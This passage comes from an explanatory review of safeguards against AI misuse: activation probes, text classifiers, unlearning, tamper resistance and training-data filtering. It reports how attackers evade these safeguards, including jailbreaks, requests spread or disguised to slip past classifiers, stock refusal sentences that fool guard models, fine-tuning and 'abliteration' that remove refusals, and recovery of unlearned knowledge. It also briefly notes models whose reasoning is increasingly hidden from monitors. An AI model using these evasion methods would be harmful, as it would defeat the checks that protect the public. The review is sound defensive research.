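*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic dealt with this. Anthropic weighted each token's training error by e^s, where s is the token's sum before conversion to a probability, and rescaled the weights to add up to one. If three tokens have sums of −4, 0 and 3, their weights are about 0.1%, 4.7% and 95.2%. The tokens that look most harmful therefore count most in training, and the harmless opening counts little. Anthropic also averaged the sums over 16 tokens so that one odd token could not trigger an alert. Each change made the probe better at catching recorded jailbreaks,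 and using both worked best.

Probes also take very little computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe that reads every layer of a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. Running a separate 4-billion-parameter model to judge the text would take about 8 billion, roughly 21,000 times as many.

### Classifiers that read text

Anthropic's earlier system used only text. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a "constitution", a list of plain-language rules about which content to allow and which to block. A model without refusal training wrote examples of both kinds, and the researchers varied them by translating them, rewording them and adding known jailbreaks. They then fine-tuned language models on the examples to act as classifiers. One classifier reads the user's prompt, and another reads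 the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off.

The researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Participants had to get it to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They spent an estimated 4,720 hours trying (90% confidence interval 3,242 to 7,417). Nobody got all ten questions answered in even half the detail that an unprotected model would give. One report seemed to succeed only because a bug let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged the reply.

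The prototype refused far more requests than later versions did. Sharma and colleagues then trained smaller classifiers for a more practical version that blocks information about chemical weapons. These raised the refusal rate on real Claude traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the cost of running the model by 23.7%. In an automated test, the system refused more than 95% of jailbreak attempts with the classifiers and 14% without them. The thousands of hours of red-teaming tested the prototype, not this version. Anthropic's later public challenge produced a universal jailbreak.

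### Why most alerts can be false

Monitors have the same problem as the judges in red-teaming, whose alarms are mostly false when successful attacks are rare. Harmful conversations are probably far rarer than that in ordinary traffic. Suppose 100 of a chatbot's 10 million conversations are harmful. A monitor that detects 95% of harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones will raise 95 true alerts and about 10,000 false ones. If the company blocked every flagged conversation, it would block about 105 harmless ones for each harmful one.

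A second stage can reduce false alerts by checking only the flagged conversations. Suppose a larger classifier detects 95% of the harmful conversations it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. About 90 true alerts and 100 false ones remain, so nearly half are real. The larger classifier reads only about one conversation in a thousand, but the system misses about five more harmful conversations than the first stage did alone.

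These figures assume that the second stage can easily recognise the first stage's mistakes. A harmless conversation that one classifier wrongly flags, such as a security professional asking how an attack works, may well be difficult for another. If the second stage wrongly flagged 20% of these difficult cases, about 2,000 false alerts would remain.

The second stage also lets a developer make the first stage more sensitive. If the first stage caught 99 of the 100 harmful conversations but also flagged 5% of harmless ones, the larger classifier would have to read about 500,000 conversations and would raise about 94 true alerts. To keep false alerts to 100, it could wrongly flag only one in 5,000 of the harmless conversations it received.

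### Anthropic's combined system

Cunningham and colleagues began with weaknesses they had found in the text classifiers. Some attackers spread a harmful request across a longer, harmless-looking text. Others made the model disguise its answers so that they looked innocent to a classifier that had not seen the prompt. Two attacks of these kinds lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. But the size of the loss varied so much that the researchers expected attackers to find versions that reduced performance less.

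They first replaced the separate prompt and reply classifiers with one that reads both together. This made harmful content harder to disguise, but it cost 50% more to run. They then put a smaller classifier in front of it, and later replaced the smaller classifier with a linear probe.

In the final version, the probe reads the activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5 in every conversation. If its score passes a threshold, a text classifier reads the conversation too, and the system combines the two:

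z = 0.55 × z_probe + 0.45 × z_classifier

Each z is a score before conversion to a probability. If the probe gives 3 and the classifier gives −2, the weighted sum is 1.65 − 0.9 = 0.75. The probe's strong evidence of harm therefore outweighs the classifier's weaker evidence that the conversation is harmless.

The researchers counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it got at least six of eight weapons questions answered in at least half the detail of an unprotected model. These are the results for the four designs, with computing cost relative to the first:

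| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Requests refused in real traffic | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% | 100% |
| One classifier reading both together | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% | 150% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% | 27.8% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% | 3.5% |

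The first design in the table is a newer implementation of the 2025 system, so its refusal rate is below 0.38%. If the first design's classifiers still add about 24% to the cost of running the model, the final design would add less than 1%.

The saving is the clearest result. The final system's refusal rate, measured over a month of traffic, was slightly higher than those of the two earlier designs. That rate includes correct refusals, but if weapons requests are as rare as in the example above, nearly all refusals were false alarms. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, so the classifier had to clear more than 99% of what it received.

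The evidence that the final system is also the most robust is weaker. Red-teamers spent about 1,736 hours on it and found one high-risk vulnerability, which took 30 hours. No attack got the system to answer all eight questions with even half the detail an unprotected model gives. But if the final system had been as vulnerable as the first, red-teamers would have found an average of 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time. The designs also guarded different models, and the questions and prizes changed between tests.

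The bounty also missed some attacks on the third design. Participants found no attack that got answers to all eight questions, but experts working outside the bounty used automated tools and substantial effort to find universal jailbreaks.

### Google's probes for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because defenders often ask for the same things as attackers, and many of their requests look like ordinary programming. The probes read activations from one middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash while it processes the user's input. They do not examine the model's replies, so they could miss a conversation in which only the answer reveals the harm.

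The researchers scored each monitor on a single error measure that combined missed attacks with false alarms and gave the most weight to false alarms on ordinary requests. Their best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro asked to judge the same inputs, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

A system can also combine the probe with a language model. It lets a request through if the probe's score is very low, flags it if the score is very high, and sends only the cases in between to the language model. When the language model judged 8% of requests, the combination made fewer errors than either did alone, though the margins of uncertainty were wide.

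The probes' main weakness was long inputs. Many probes average their scores over all tokens, which can hide a short harmful passage in a long document. If 20 harmful tokens score 5 each and 80 harmless ones score −1 each, the average is 0.2, just above a threshold of 0. With 1,980 harmless tokens instead of 80, the average falls to −0.94, and the probe misses the passage.

Training on long inputs would have cost more than ten times as much, so Kramár and colleagues instead designed probes that take the highest score of any token. That score does not fall however much harmless text surrounds a harmful passage. But a single misleading token can cause a false alarm, so these probes compute several different scores at each token and add up the highest value of each.

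This largely solved the problem of length, but jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations still caused problems. The researchers also say their techniques did not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive attacks. Google has nevertheless deployed such probes in Gemini. They can still catch people who barely disguise their harmful requests, and they take almost no compute to run.

### A probe that did better than a text monitor

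Both companies use the probe as a first check that takes little compute, before a stronger text classifier. Reflection AI, another developer, built a probe that did better than a text monitor. Alfano, Stein and colleagues trained it on more than a million labelled pieces of conversation in which AI agents used software tools (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). The probe has about 350,000 trainable parameters, compared with 501 billion parameters in Beam, the model it monitors.

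The probe keeps a running memory of the conversation, so each score depends on earlier messages as well as the current token. The labels are also more precise, because a language model divided each conversation into separate requests, actions and explanations and judged each one. The probe could therefore learn to distinguish a harmful request from the harmless refusal that followed it.

The researchers set the threshold so that the probe flagged at most 5% of harmless conversations in a validation set. The probe then detected 93.1% of the harmful pieces in new conversations, compared with 72.7% for a monitor that used the language model Kimi K3 to read the text. Beam's output slowed by 0.6% with 64 users at once and an extra graphics processor for the probe.

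A 5% false-alarm rate would be far too high for ordinary traffic, producing half a million false alerts in 10 million conversations. The harmless conversations in this test were deliberately difficult, though, so the rate in normal use should be lower. The comparison may also favour the probe, because the same method labelled both its training examples and the test conversations. Some of its lead could come from learning how that method applies the rules.

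Alfano and colleagues also replayed attacks that Gray Swan had adapted to Beam. Adding the probe cut the estimated success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attackers had no chance to adapt to the probe, because it was not there when they made their attempts. The estimate also counts an attack as blocked if the probe flags it at any point before the reply ends, though a user watching the reply appear may already have read something useful by then.

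### Whether the layers fail together

A probe is most useful when it catches attacks that other safeguards miss. Cunningham and colleagues found some evidence that their probe does this. On jailbreak attempts, its scores agreed less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers. These results are encouraging, especially since they had trained the probe to match another text classifier's judgements.

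That comparison was between monitors, however, and a probe may share more failures with the model it reads. If disguising a request stops the model from representing it as harmful, the model may fail to refuse it and the probe may miss it too. In the *HARC* experiments described earlier, disguising a request as code suppressed the signals for both harmfulness and refusal. A separate text classifier processes the words with its own weights, so it might not make the same mistake.

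Suppose a model refuses 90% of attacks, and a probe detects 95% of all attacks. If their failures are independent, 0.5% of attacks get past both. But if the probe detects every attack the model refuses and only half of those the model answers, 5% get past both. The probe detects 95% of all attacks in either case, so a developer who measured only that rate would not notice the tenfold difference in risk.

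A monitor that reads a model's activations would probably catch some of the attacks that the model fails to refuse. The model has to understand a disguised request to answer it usefully, and the monitor may be able to detect that understanding in the activations. Experiments on attacks that the model fails to refuse could show how often this happens.

Another weakness of two-stage systems is that an attacker only has to defeat the first stage. If the probe's score stays below the threshold, the conversation never reaches the second classifier. A sensitive probe makes evasion harder, which is a good reason for Anthropic to send 5.5% of its traffic to the second stage even though it refuses only 0.05%. But Bailey and colleagues' attacks, which disguised the activations, suggest that a skilled attacker could still keep the score low enough.

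Probes can also fail on new kinds of input even when no one is trying to evade them. Zhou and colleagues' probe, for example, stopped working once the model had begun its reply by agreeing to help. A high score on familiar kinds of conversation is therefore weak evidence that a probe will work on new ones.

### When a refusal looks safe

Text classifiers can also miss harmful content. Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *When Refusal Looks Safe*, tested nine guard models, which are language models trained to label prompts and replies as harmful or harmless. Adding a stock refusal sentence to a harmful reply, without removing the harmful content, often changed a guard model's label from harmful to harmless.

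WildGuard was the worst affected when the refusal sentence came at the start of a reply. In one test, at least one of three refusal sentences changed its verdict on 37.7% of the harmful replies. Three unrelated sentences did so on only 0.7%, so extra text alone does not explain the result. Adding the refusal in the middle or at the end of a reply also changed verdicts, and smaller guards were generally more vulnerable than larger ones from the same family.

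The likely cause is the training data. Developers often collect harmless examples from models that refuse harmful requests, and harmful examples from models that do not. WildGuard's training set contains 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts, all labelled "unharmful". A guard can do well on such data by learning to recognise refusals instead of checking whether the rest of the reply is dangerous. Two guards trained on a more varied set of safe replies changed their verdicts only about 5% of the time, little more than they did for unrelated sentences.

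Feng and colleagues partly fixed the problem by suppressing a small number of components inside the guards. When the refusal came first, this cut the average rate of changed verdicts across seven guards from 16.4% to 3.4%. The guards still recognised real refusals about as well as before.

Monitors that read activations could also make this mistake. A probe trained on the same examples could learn the same shortcut, and one trained to match a text classifier's judgements could reproduce the classifier's errors.

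### Seeing what the text does not show

The other argument for reading activations is that a model's text may reveal less and less of its reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. A monitor that reads only text could miss a harmful plan that the model never writes down.

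This concern applies mainly to misbehaviour by the models themselves. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes an internal system that starts with probes, then uses a model to review suspicious cases and an AI agent to investigate them. In misuse, the user usually has to receive the harmful help as text, which a text monitor can read. Activations could still help if the answer is in code or its purpose is unclear.

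Probes detect only what they were trained to detect from labelled examples. An alternative is to use individual neurons, the small units in a model's MLP layers, as ready-made detectors. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, chose neurons in open-weight models by looking at which texts activated them and how the neurons affected the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They may therefore be most useful for a new kind of misuse, before a developer has collected enough examples to train a probe.

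Another approach is to translate activations into ordinary language. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a model to do this together. The first receives an activation, h, and writes a description of it, z. The second receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation, producing R(z). Training reduces the squared distance between the two:

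‖h − R(z)‖²

A description of an activation can be judged without knowing in advance what the activation means, because a description that leaves out too much will lead to a poor reconstruction. The trained systems scored between 0.6 and 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect.

The descriptions have already helped researchers find faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker, which led the researchers to training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but not the replies.

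But a description can reconstruct the activations well and still include false details, such as naming a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Descriptions usually get the general theme right, and claims that recur over several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. That may be enough for an investigator looking for leads, but a company deciding whether to ban a user would need to check the conversation itself. The method also needs far more compute than a probe, because a full-sized language model has to write each description.

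By December 2026, Anthropic was basing some of its production monitors on tools that translate activations into text. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

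## Do safeguards survive when users can change the model's weights?

Someone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without its probes and filters. Only the safeguards the developer trained into the model remain, and further training can weaken those too.

This matters more as open-weight models improve. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 was approaching the performance of the leading American models in July 2026. Anthropic, which sells closed models, argued the same month that open-weight models may carry a higher risk of misuse. It opposed a ban, but called for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed.

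People who want an open-weight model without refusals can often download one ready-made. Hobbyists now publish "abliterated" models, whose weights they have altered to remove the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues described. In November 2026, *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reported over 9,000 models with "abliterated" in their names on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models. People have downloaded some of them millions of times, but safety researchers use them too, so the download counts don't show how many people are planning harm.

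### How fine-tuning weakens refusals

Customers can also weaken a closed model's refusals if the developer lets them fine-tune it. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi et al., 2023) studied Meta's open Llama models and OpenAI's fine-tuning service for GPT-3.5 Turbo. It concluded that the safeguards of the time could restrict a finished model's harmful behaviour but did not cover the risks of letting users train it further. Harmful training examples weakened refusals most, but harmless, commonly used datasets also weakened them, so a customer could make a model less safe without meaning to.

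Shallow alignment probably partly explains why fine-tuning on harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals. If refusal training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply, then examples in which the model always starts by helping will shift those tokens back toward compliance.

A company that sells fine-tuning can screen the examples customers submit, which should catch anyone who openly submits weapons instructions. Screening works much less well against harmless data that happens to weaken refusals, so the company also needs to test the fine-tuned model and keep filtering its answers. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes AI companies' current defences against misuse as a mix of refusal training, classifiers and vetting of who may use which model. Classifiers and vetting can still work after fine-tuning, but the refusals may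 not. Outsiders can't easily tell how strictly each company applies these controls to fine-tuned models.

Protection for a downloaded model has to survive whatever retraining its new owner chooses to do.

### Unlearning

One approach is to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished model. Developers collect a "forget set" of text about the dangerous subject and a "retain set" of everything they want to keep. The simplest method then adjusts the weights to minimise

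−L_forget + λ L_retain

where each L is the model's average loss on one set, and λ (lambda) sets how much weight to give to keeping the rest. The minus sign rewards the model for predicting the dangerous text badly. Suppose the model gives the right answer to a virology question a probability of 80%, which is a loss of 0.22. If training lowers that probability to 1%, the loss rises to 4.6. The objective counts this as a success whether the fact has gone from the weights or some later step in the computation now suppresses it. RMU, the method described earlier that pushes activations for dangerous text towards a random vector, has the same ambiguity.

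In 2024, Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearning removes facts from a model or only hides them, in which case they should be easier to recover. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, they fine-tuned models on some of the forgotten facts and then asked about others that nobody could work out from the first group. Accuracy on the second group returned to 88% of its level before unlearning. The models could not have learned those answers from the fine-tuning, so most of them must still have been in the weights.

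Łucki and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by attacking unlearned models in several ways, some of which required access to the weights. According to the survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), they found no meaningful difference in robustness between unlearning and ordinary safety fine-tuning. Both methods mostly hide what the model has learned.

In November 2026 Shone and Dunlap looked directly for hidden knowledge in publicly available models that other researchers had trained to forget the cybersecurity part of WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects. In the usual test, the model picks A, B, C or D, and by that measure some of the models did little better than the 25% expected from guessing. Shone and Dunlap instead removed the letters and compared the probabilities each model gave to the full text of the four answers.

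The two tests can give very different results. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 20% and each wrong one 2% before unlearning, and 0.4% and 0.1% afterward. The model will now rarely write the right answer, but it still ranks that answer first. 新智元 reports that 14 of the 23 models did this on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning.

The researchers found that unlearning hid the models' knowledge in two main ways. In some models, text about cybersecurity acted like the trigger of a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that particular inputs switch on) and scrambled the computation that followed. The methods that looked most successful on the multiple-choice test had this effect. For two of them, the researchers removed the one direction in which unlearning had shifted the activations, and the share of questions on which the right answer ranked first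 rose from 32–47% to 72–84%.

Other models computed the answer in their middle layers and then suppressed it near the output. Unlearning had made certain neurons, already active on all kinds of text, 3 to 50 times as strong. In a few models, the researchers made some of the suppressed answers rank first again by restoring only a few dozen of the model's about 460,000 neurons.

The other nine models may have lost more of the knowledge, or they may have hidden it in a way this test could not detect. Some newer methods aim to remove knowledge more precisely. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) describes one that breaks the weights of a model's MLP layers into interpretable features, finds those that represent a chosen concept and deletes them. It lowered accuracy on the chosen concept to as little as 7.7% and was up to 38% more robust than earlier methods,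 though those methods were weak.

Precise deletion is also likely to be difficult. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in a Llama chatbot that adds the name "John" both when the question is about John the Ripper, a program for cracking passwords, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. For 15 of the 18 facts tested, making a model get the fact wrong took changes to between 44 and 273 neurons. Deleting all the neurons behind a dangerous fact would therefore probably damage some harmless facts, while deleting too few would leave the dangerous fact recoverable.

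### Training against simulated tampering

Ordinary unlearning checks what a model can do now, but an attacker cares about what it can do after more training. Tamper-resistant training tries to control the second. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Tamirisa and colleagues presented the best-known version, TAR. At each step the developer copies the model, fine-tunes the copy as an attacker would, and measures how much dangerous ability has returned. The developer then adjusts the original weights so that the next attack will recover less. In outline, the training minimises

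L_retain(θ) + λ × average of L_tamper( a(θ) )

Here θ (theta) stands for the model's weights and a(θ) for the weights after a simulated attack a. The average is over many such attacks, and L_tamper is low if the attacked model still lacks the dangerous ability.

Suppose two versions of a model both score 25% on a four-choice test of dangerous knowledge. After 100 steps of fine-tuning, one scores 60% and the other 30%. A developer who tests them only before fine-tuning can't tell them apart, but this objective favours the second. The survey of unlearning describes the difference geometrically. A common unlearning method leaves the weights in a sharp, narrow dip in the loss, so a small change moves them out of it. Training against the worst nearby change to the weights is meant to find a wider dip.

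Tamirisa and colleagues tested TAR's biosecurity protections against 26 fine-tuning attacks, and its chemical security and cybersecurity protections against 24 each. The attacks typically ran for 500 steps and varied in their training data, their learning rate and whether they changed all the model's weights or only a small added set. Most of them broke the older safeguards used for comparison. TAR did better, but it was weaker against some attacks that trained only a small set of weights and against some learning rates that were not used in its training.

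Later tests of TAR were less favourable. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites two re-evaluations in which TAR struggled to resist fine-tuning. The treated models also wrote less fluently and lost abilities that the training should have preserved. Shone and Dunlap's neuron study is consistent with these results. TAR was one of the methods that suppressed answers near the output, and it had made some neurons hundreds of times as strong.

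Siddiqui, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* why a defence like this tends to disappoint. A model trained against a simulated attacker can, at best, resist attacks as strong as the simulated ones, and a real attacker may succeed by changing a minor setting. Simulating stronger attackers takes more compute because every training step includes a longer attack, while a real attacker needs compute only for the one attack that works.

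These defences are hard to compare because researchers choose different attacks, assume different attackers and measure success differently. *TamperBench* (2026) calls this a "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation" and proposes a common set of nine attacks, which its developers ran on 21 open-weight models. Without a shared set of tests, a defence that withstood 500 steps in one paper may be only as strong as one that failed after 100 in another.

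### Never teaching it in the first place

Deep Ignorance removes the dangerous text before training starts. O'Brien and colleagues wanted their models to lack knowledge related to biological weapons. They used the biology questions in WMDP as a harmless stand-in for that knowledge so that they could publish their models.

The filter has two stages because checking every document carefully would be too slow. A language model first listed technical terms from 24,453 scientific documents on the subject. About 92% of the training documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further checks. A small classifier then selected which of the rest to remove. Running it took less than 1% of the computation needed to train the model.

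The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. For the strictest version, they skipped the classifier and removed every document the word list caught, about 8% of the total in the main stage of training. For a second version, they used the classifier in the final stage, when training concentrates on high-quality text, and so kept more ordinary biology text.

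Someone who knows no biology can get 46% of the original WMDP biology questions right by always picking the longest answer. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and ran a second test in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on the second test, and their scores in other subjects showed no clear loss.

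The researchers then fine-tuned the models on up to 305 million tokens of text about the forbidden subject, over about 10,000 steps. The filtered models still substantially resisted this training. Earlier safeguards had failed within a few hundred steps at most, so this was a more than tenfold improvement.

O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breakers to a model trained on unfiltered data, in some versions with latent adversarial training as well. Against ordinary questions, these safeguards worked about as well as filtering the training data. But fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia text quickly disabled the circuit breakers, so an attacker could undo them without finding any dangerous documents. The same fine-tuning didn't increase the filtered models' knowledge of the forbidden subject, because they had no hidden knowledge of it to uncover.

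The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps is still not very many. Their attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands. They think the main obstacle would be getting good training data. WMDP, a harmless substitute for real weapons knowledge, cost more than $200,000 to produce, and the real knowledge should be harder to collect. This obstacle seems plausible for a lone amateur, but less so for a state or a well-funded group, which could pay experts to assemble the material.

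A more serious weakness is that a filtered model can still use information it is given. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the abstract. An AI agent that can search the web could find such papers itself. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the user could also have run the search, so the model may add little. That depends on how much of the difficulty is in finding the right paper and how much is in understanding it.

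Circuit breakers helped here by making a model worse at using the forbidden information even when the prompt contained it. Combining them with filtering also protected better against prompts that included worked examples. But no combination stopped an attacker who first fine-tuned the model and then supplied the information.

The researchers also tried to suppress the knowledge further by training models on false information about the subject. This had little additional effect, and in some cases it raised the models' scores. The researchers suspect that text that sounded like biology made the models better at guessing.

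### Filtering in released models

OpenAI filtered some dangerous chemical and biological material out of the training text for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025. It then fine-tuned the larger model as an attacker might, to see how capable it could become in biology and hacking. OpenAI concluded that even this version did not reach its threshold for high risk in either area. It was sensible to run this test before an irreversible release, but the result doesn't show how much the filter helped, because the model might have stayed below the threshold without it.

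In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) list OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic among the developers that filter their pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues looked at such announcements in 2025 and found that none gave precise details of what and how much the developer had removed, or of how anyone had checked that the filter worked. The strongest public evidence for filtering therefore comes from research models far weaker than the products filtering is supposed to protect.

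Filters also remove harmless documents and miss hazardous ones. Shilov and colleagues note that when the classifier from Deep Ignorance was set to catch 98% of hazardous documents, only 44% of the documents it flagged were hazardous. At that setting, it would still miss 2,000 hazardous documents in a training set that contained 100,000. Larger models learn more from each example, so the missed documents could matter more as models grow. A developer who discovers after training that too many got through has to train the model again.

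### Keeping dangerous knowledge in a removable part

Gradient routing is meant to get round the labelling problem. The developer trains the model on all the data in a way that concentrates dangerous knowledge in one part of the network, then deletes that part. Shilov and colleagues' version reserves some neurons and attention heads in every layer for this knowledge. Text labelled as dangerous updates only the reserved weights. The reserved part is switched off during training on text labelled as safe, so the rest of the model learns to work without it. Unlabelled text can update any of the weights.

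The last rule makes the method tolerant of mistakes. If a document about viruses is mistakenly left unlabeled, the reserved weights already predict such text well, and most of what the model learns from the document tends to end up in those weights. If a filter missed the same document, what the model learned from it would be spread through the whole model.

The team trained a model with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They then fine-tuned it on biology until it predicted the subject as well as a model that had trained on everything:

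| Method | Biology text needed to relearn the subject |
|---|---|
| Unlearning with RMU | 13 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology articles | 85 million tokens |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and earth science | 92 million tokens |
| Gradient routing | 92 million tokens |

Gradient routing matched the strict filter and offered a better trade-off between removing biology knowledge and keeping other knowledge, but it made training on general knowledge about 6% less efficient. Relearning the biology after gradient routing took about seven times as much text as after unlearning with RMU, which fits the view that RMU leaves most of the knowledge in place.

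Roland and colleagues extended the idea in 2026 with a method called GRAM, which gives each dangerous subject its own removable module. Each layer's output is

h_out = m₁E₁(h_in) + m₂E₂(h_in) + … + m_N E_N(h_in)

where h_in is the list of activations entering the layer and E₁ is the general-purpose part, which is always on (m₁ = 1). The other E's are small modules for subjects such as virology, and each has a switch, m, that is either 1 or 0. In their main experiment, virology text always trained the virology module but trained the general weights only half the time. On general text the model sometimes ran with a random module switched on, so that it would work well in any configuration.

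With four modules, one training run produces a model with 16 possible configurations. A developer could give a vetted laboratory the version with the virology module and everyone else the version without it. To protect an open-weight model, the developer would have to delete that module before publishing the weights, because anyone who downloaded them could otherwise switch it back on.

The researchers trained a model with 800 million parameters on general text, computer code and scientific papers, with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module removed its subject nearly as well as filtering that subject out of the training data. They then fine-tuned each model on about half a million tokens of the missing subject. The filtered and modular models regained little of their ability in it, while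 a model treated with an unlearning method returned almost to the level of one trained on everything. When half of the training data had no labels, GRAM, the modular method, removed the subjects much more thoroughly than filtering did.

That attack used only about one six-hundredth as much text as the one in Deep Ignorance. Roland and colleagues say it represents a limited adversary, and they expect that an adversary with much more data could partly recover even filtered knowledge. The results held for models of up to 5 billion parameters. The gap between a model trained on everything and one of the same size trained without a subject was wider for larger models, though these were still better at the missing subjects than smaller ones.

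The experiments also measured only how well the models predicted text, not whether they could help with a real task. The researchers have not yet worked out how to turn a modular model into a chatbot. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* says the company has not used GRAM in any of its products and isn't sure it ever will.

### Lacking knowledge and declining to use it

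These results weaken the case for internal control as a safeguard for open models. Circuit breakers, RMU and TAR act on activations or weights, but fine-tuning can undo much of their effect. Orgad and colleagues, for example, used fine-tuning to restore harmful writing to their pruned models. These methods change how a model uses its knowledge. Filtering and gradient routing hold up better because they affect what the general-purpose weights learn during pretraining, when the knowledge would otherwise spread through them.

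Internal methods are still useful for closed models, because a hidden ability can be hard to reach for someone who can only send messages. They also help when a prompt contains information that filtering removed from the training data, as the questions with the abstract supplied showed. For a model whose weights anyone can download, the evidence strongly favours filtering, so that the model never learns the material in the first place, at least for subjects it can do without.

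Filtering the training data does not address every danger. O'Brien and colleagues distinguish precise knowledge, which comes from a small share of the training documents, from general tendencies such as abusiveness or willingness to go along with a harmful request. When other teams filtered toxic and harmful text out of training data, their models were sometimes easier to attack. A model may need to have seen abuse to recognise it, and it can write a threatening letter without specialist knowledge. Siddiqui and colleagues add that a capable model might work out some dangerous facts from harmless ones that no filter would remove.

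Programming is the hardest case for filtering, because much of what an attacker needs in order to break into a computer is ordinary skill at reading and writing code, which is also one of the main reasons people use these models. GRAM's cybersecurity module was trained on research papers, while the general-purpose part of the model was trained on a large public collection of code. Deleting the module therefore removes what the model learned from the papers but not its ability to program.

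## Which misuse can no safeguard inside the model prevent?

Like programming skill, a single request can serve both attackers and ordinary customers. *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse* (Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli, 2026) gives the example of a port scanner, a program that finds open entry points on a network. A security team may run one to close those openings, and a criminal may run the same scan to get in through them.

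Suppose one in 1,000 people who ask a chatbot for help with a port scan is a criminal, and criminals word the request like everyone else. The request then contains no evidence of who is a criminal, so the chance that a given user is one remains one in 1,000. Better training or a better probe cannot improve on that estimate. A model that refuses everyone turns away 999 legitimate users for each criminal.

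### Harm that depends on context

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, argue that no safeguard inside the model can prevent most misuse. Their main example is phishing, in which a criminal sends an email that tricks someone into opening a harmful link or attachment. The email may say only that a deadline is close and that the details are attached. The harm is in the attachment, which the model never sees. To stop a model from writing phishing emails, a developer would have to stop it from writing ordinary work emails too. The criminal doesn't need a jailbreak, so perfect refusal training would make no difference.

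Disinformation can also consist of true statements. Someone can ask a model for accurate summaries of news stories and add misleading context afterwards. Narayanan and Kapoor cite research in which true but misleading information on social media increased vaccine hesitancy about 50 times as much as false information did.

Their third example is biological weapons. They argue that information about making pathogens is already on the internet, that the hard parts are getting materials and doing the laboratory work, and that most questions along the way would be about biology in general. The evidence on how much models help has since become more mixed. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on a test in their own specialties. But *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which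 novices using mid-2025 models did not do significantly better at laboratory work overall, though they may have done better on some steps. However much models help, a general question about growing cells looks the same whoever asks it.

Narayanan and Kapoor allow a few exceptions. Models should refuse to produce sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever anyone does with them. Reproducing memorised copyrighted text is another exception. The essay originally also listed intimate images made without the subject's consent, but they withdrew this after a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person consented. They still think a developer can reasonably make a model refuse to produce any nude images, because this restricts users much less than refusing to write any emails.

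That correction shows that missing context does not settle whether a model should refuse. Let p be the chance that a request is malicious, H the harm from helping a malicious user, and C the cost of refusing a legitimate one. Refusing is better on average if

p × H > (1 − p) × C

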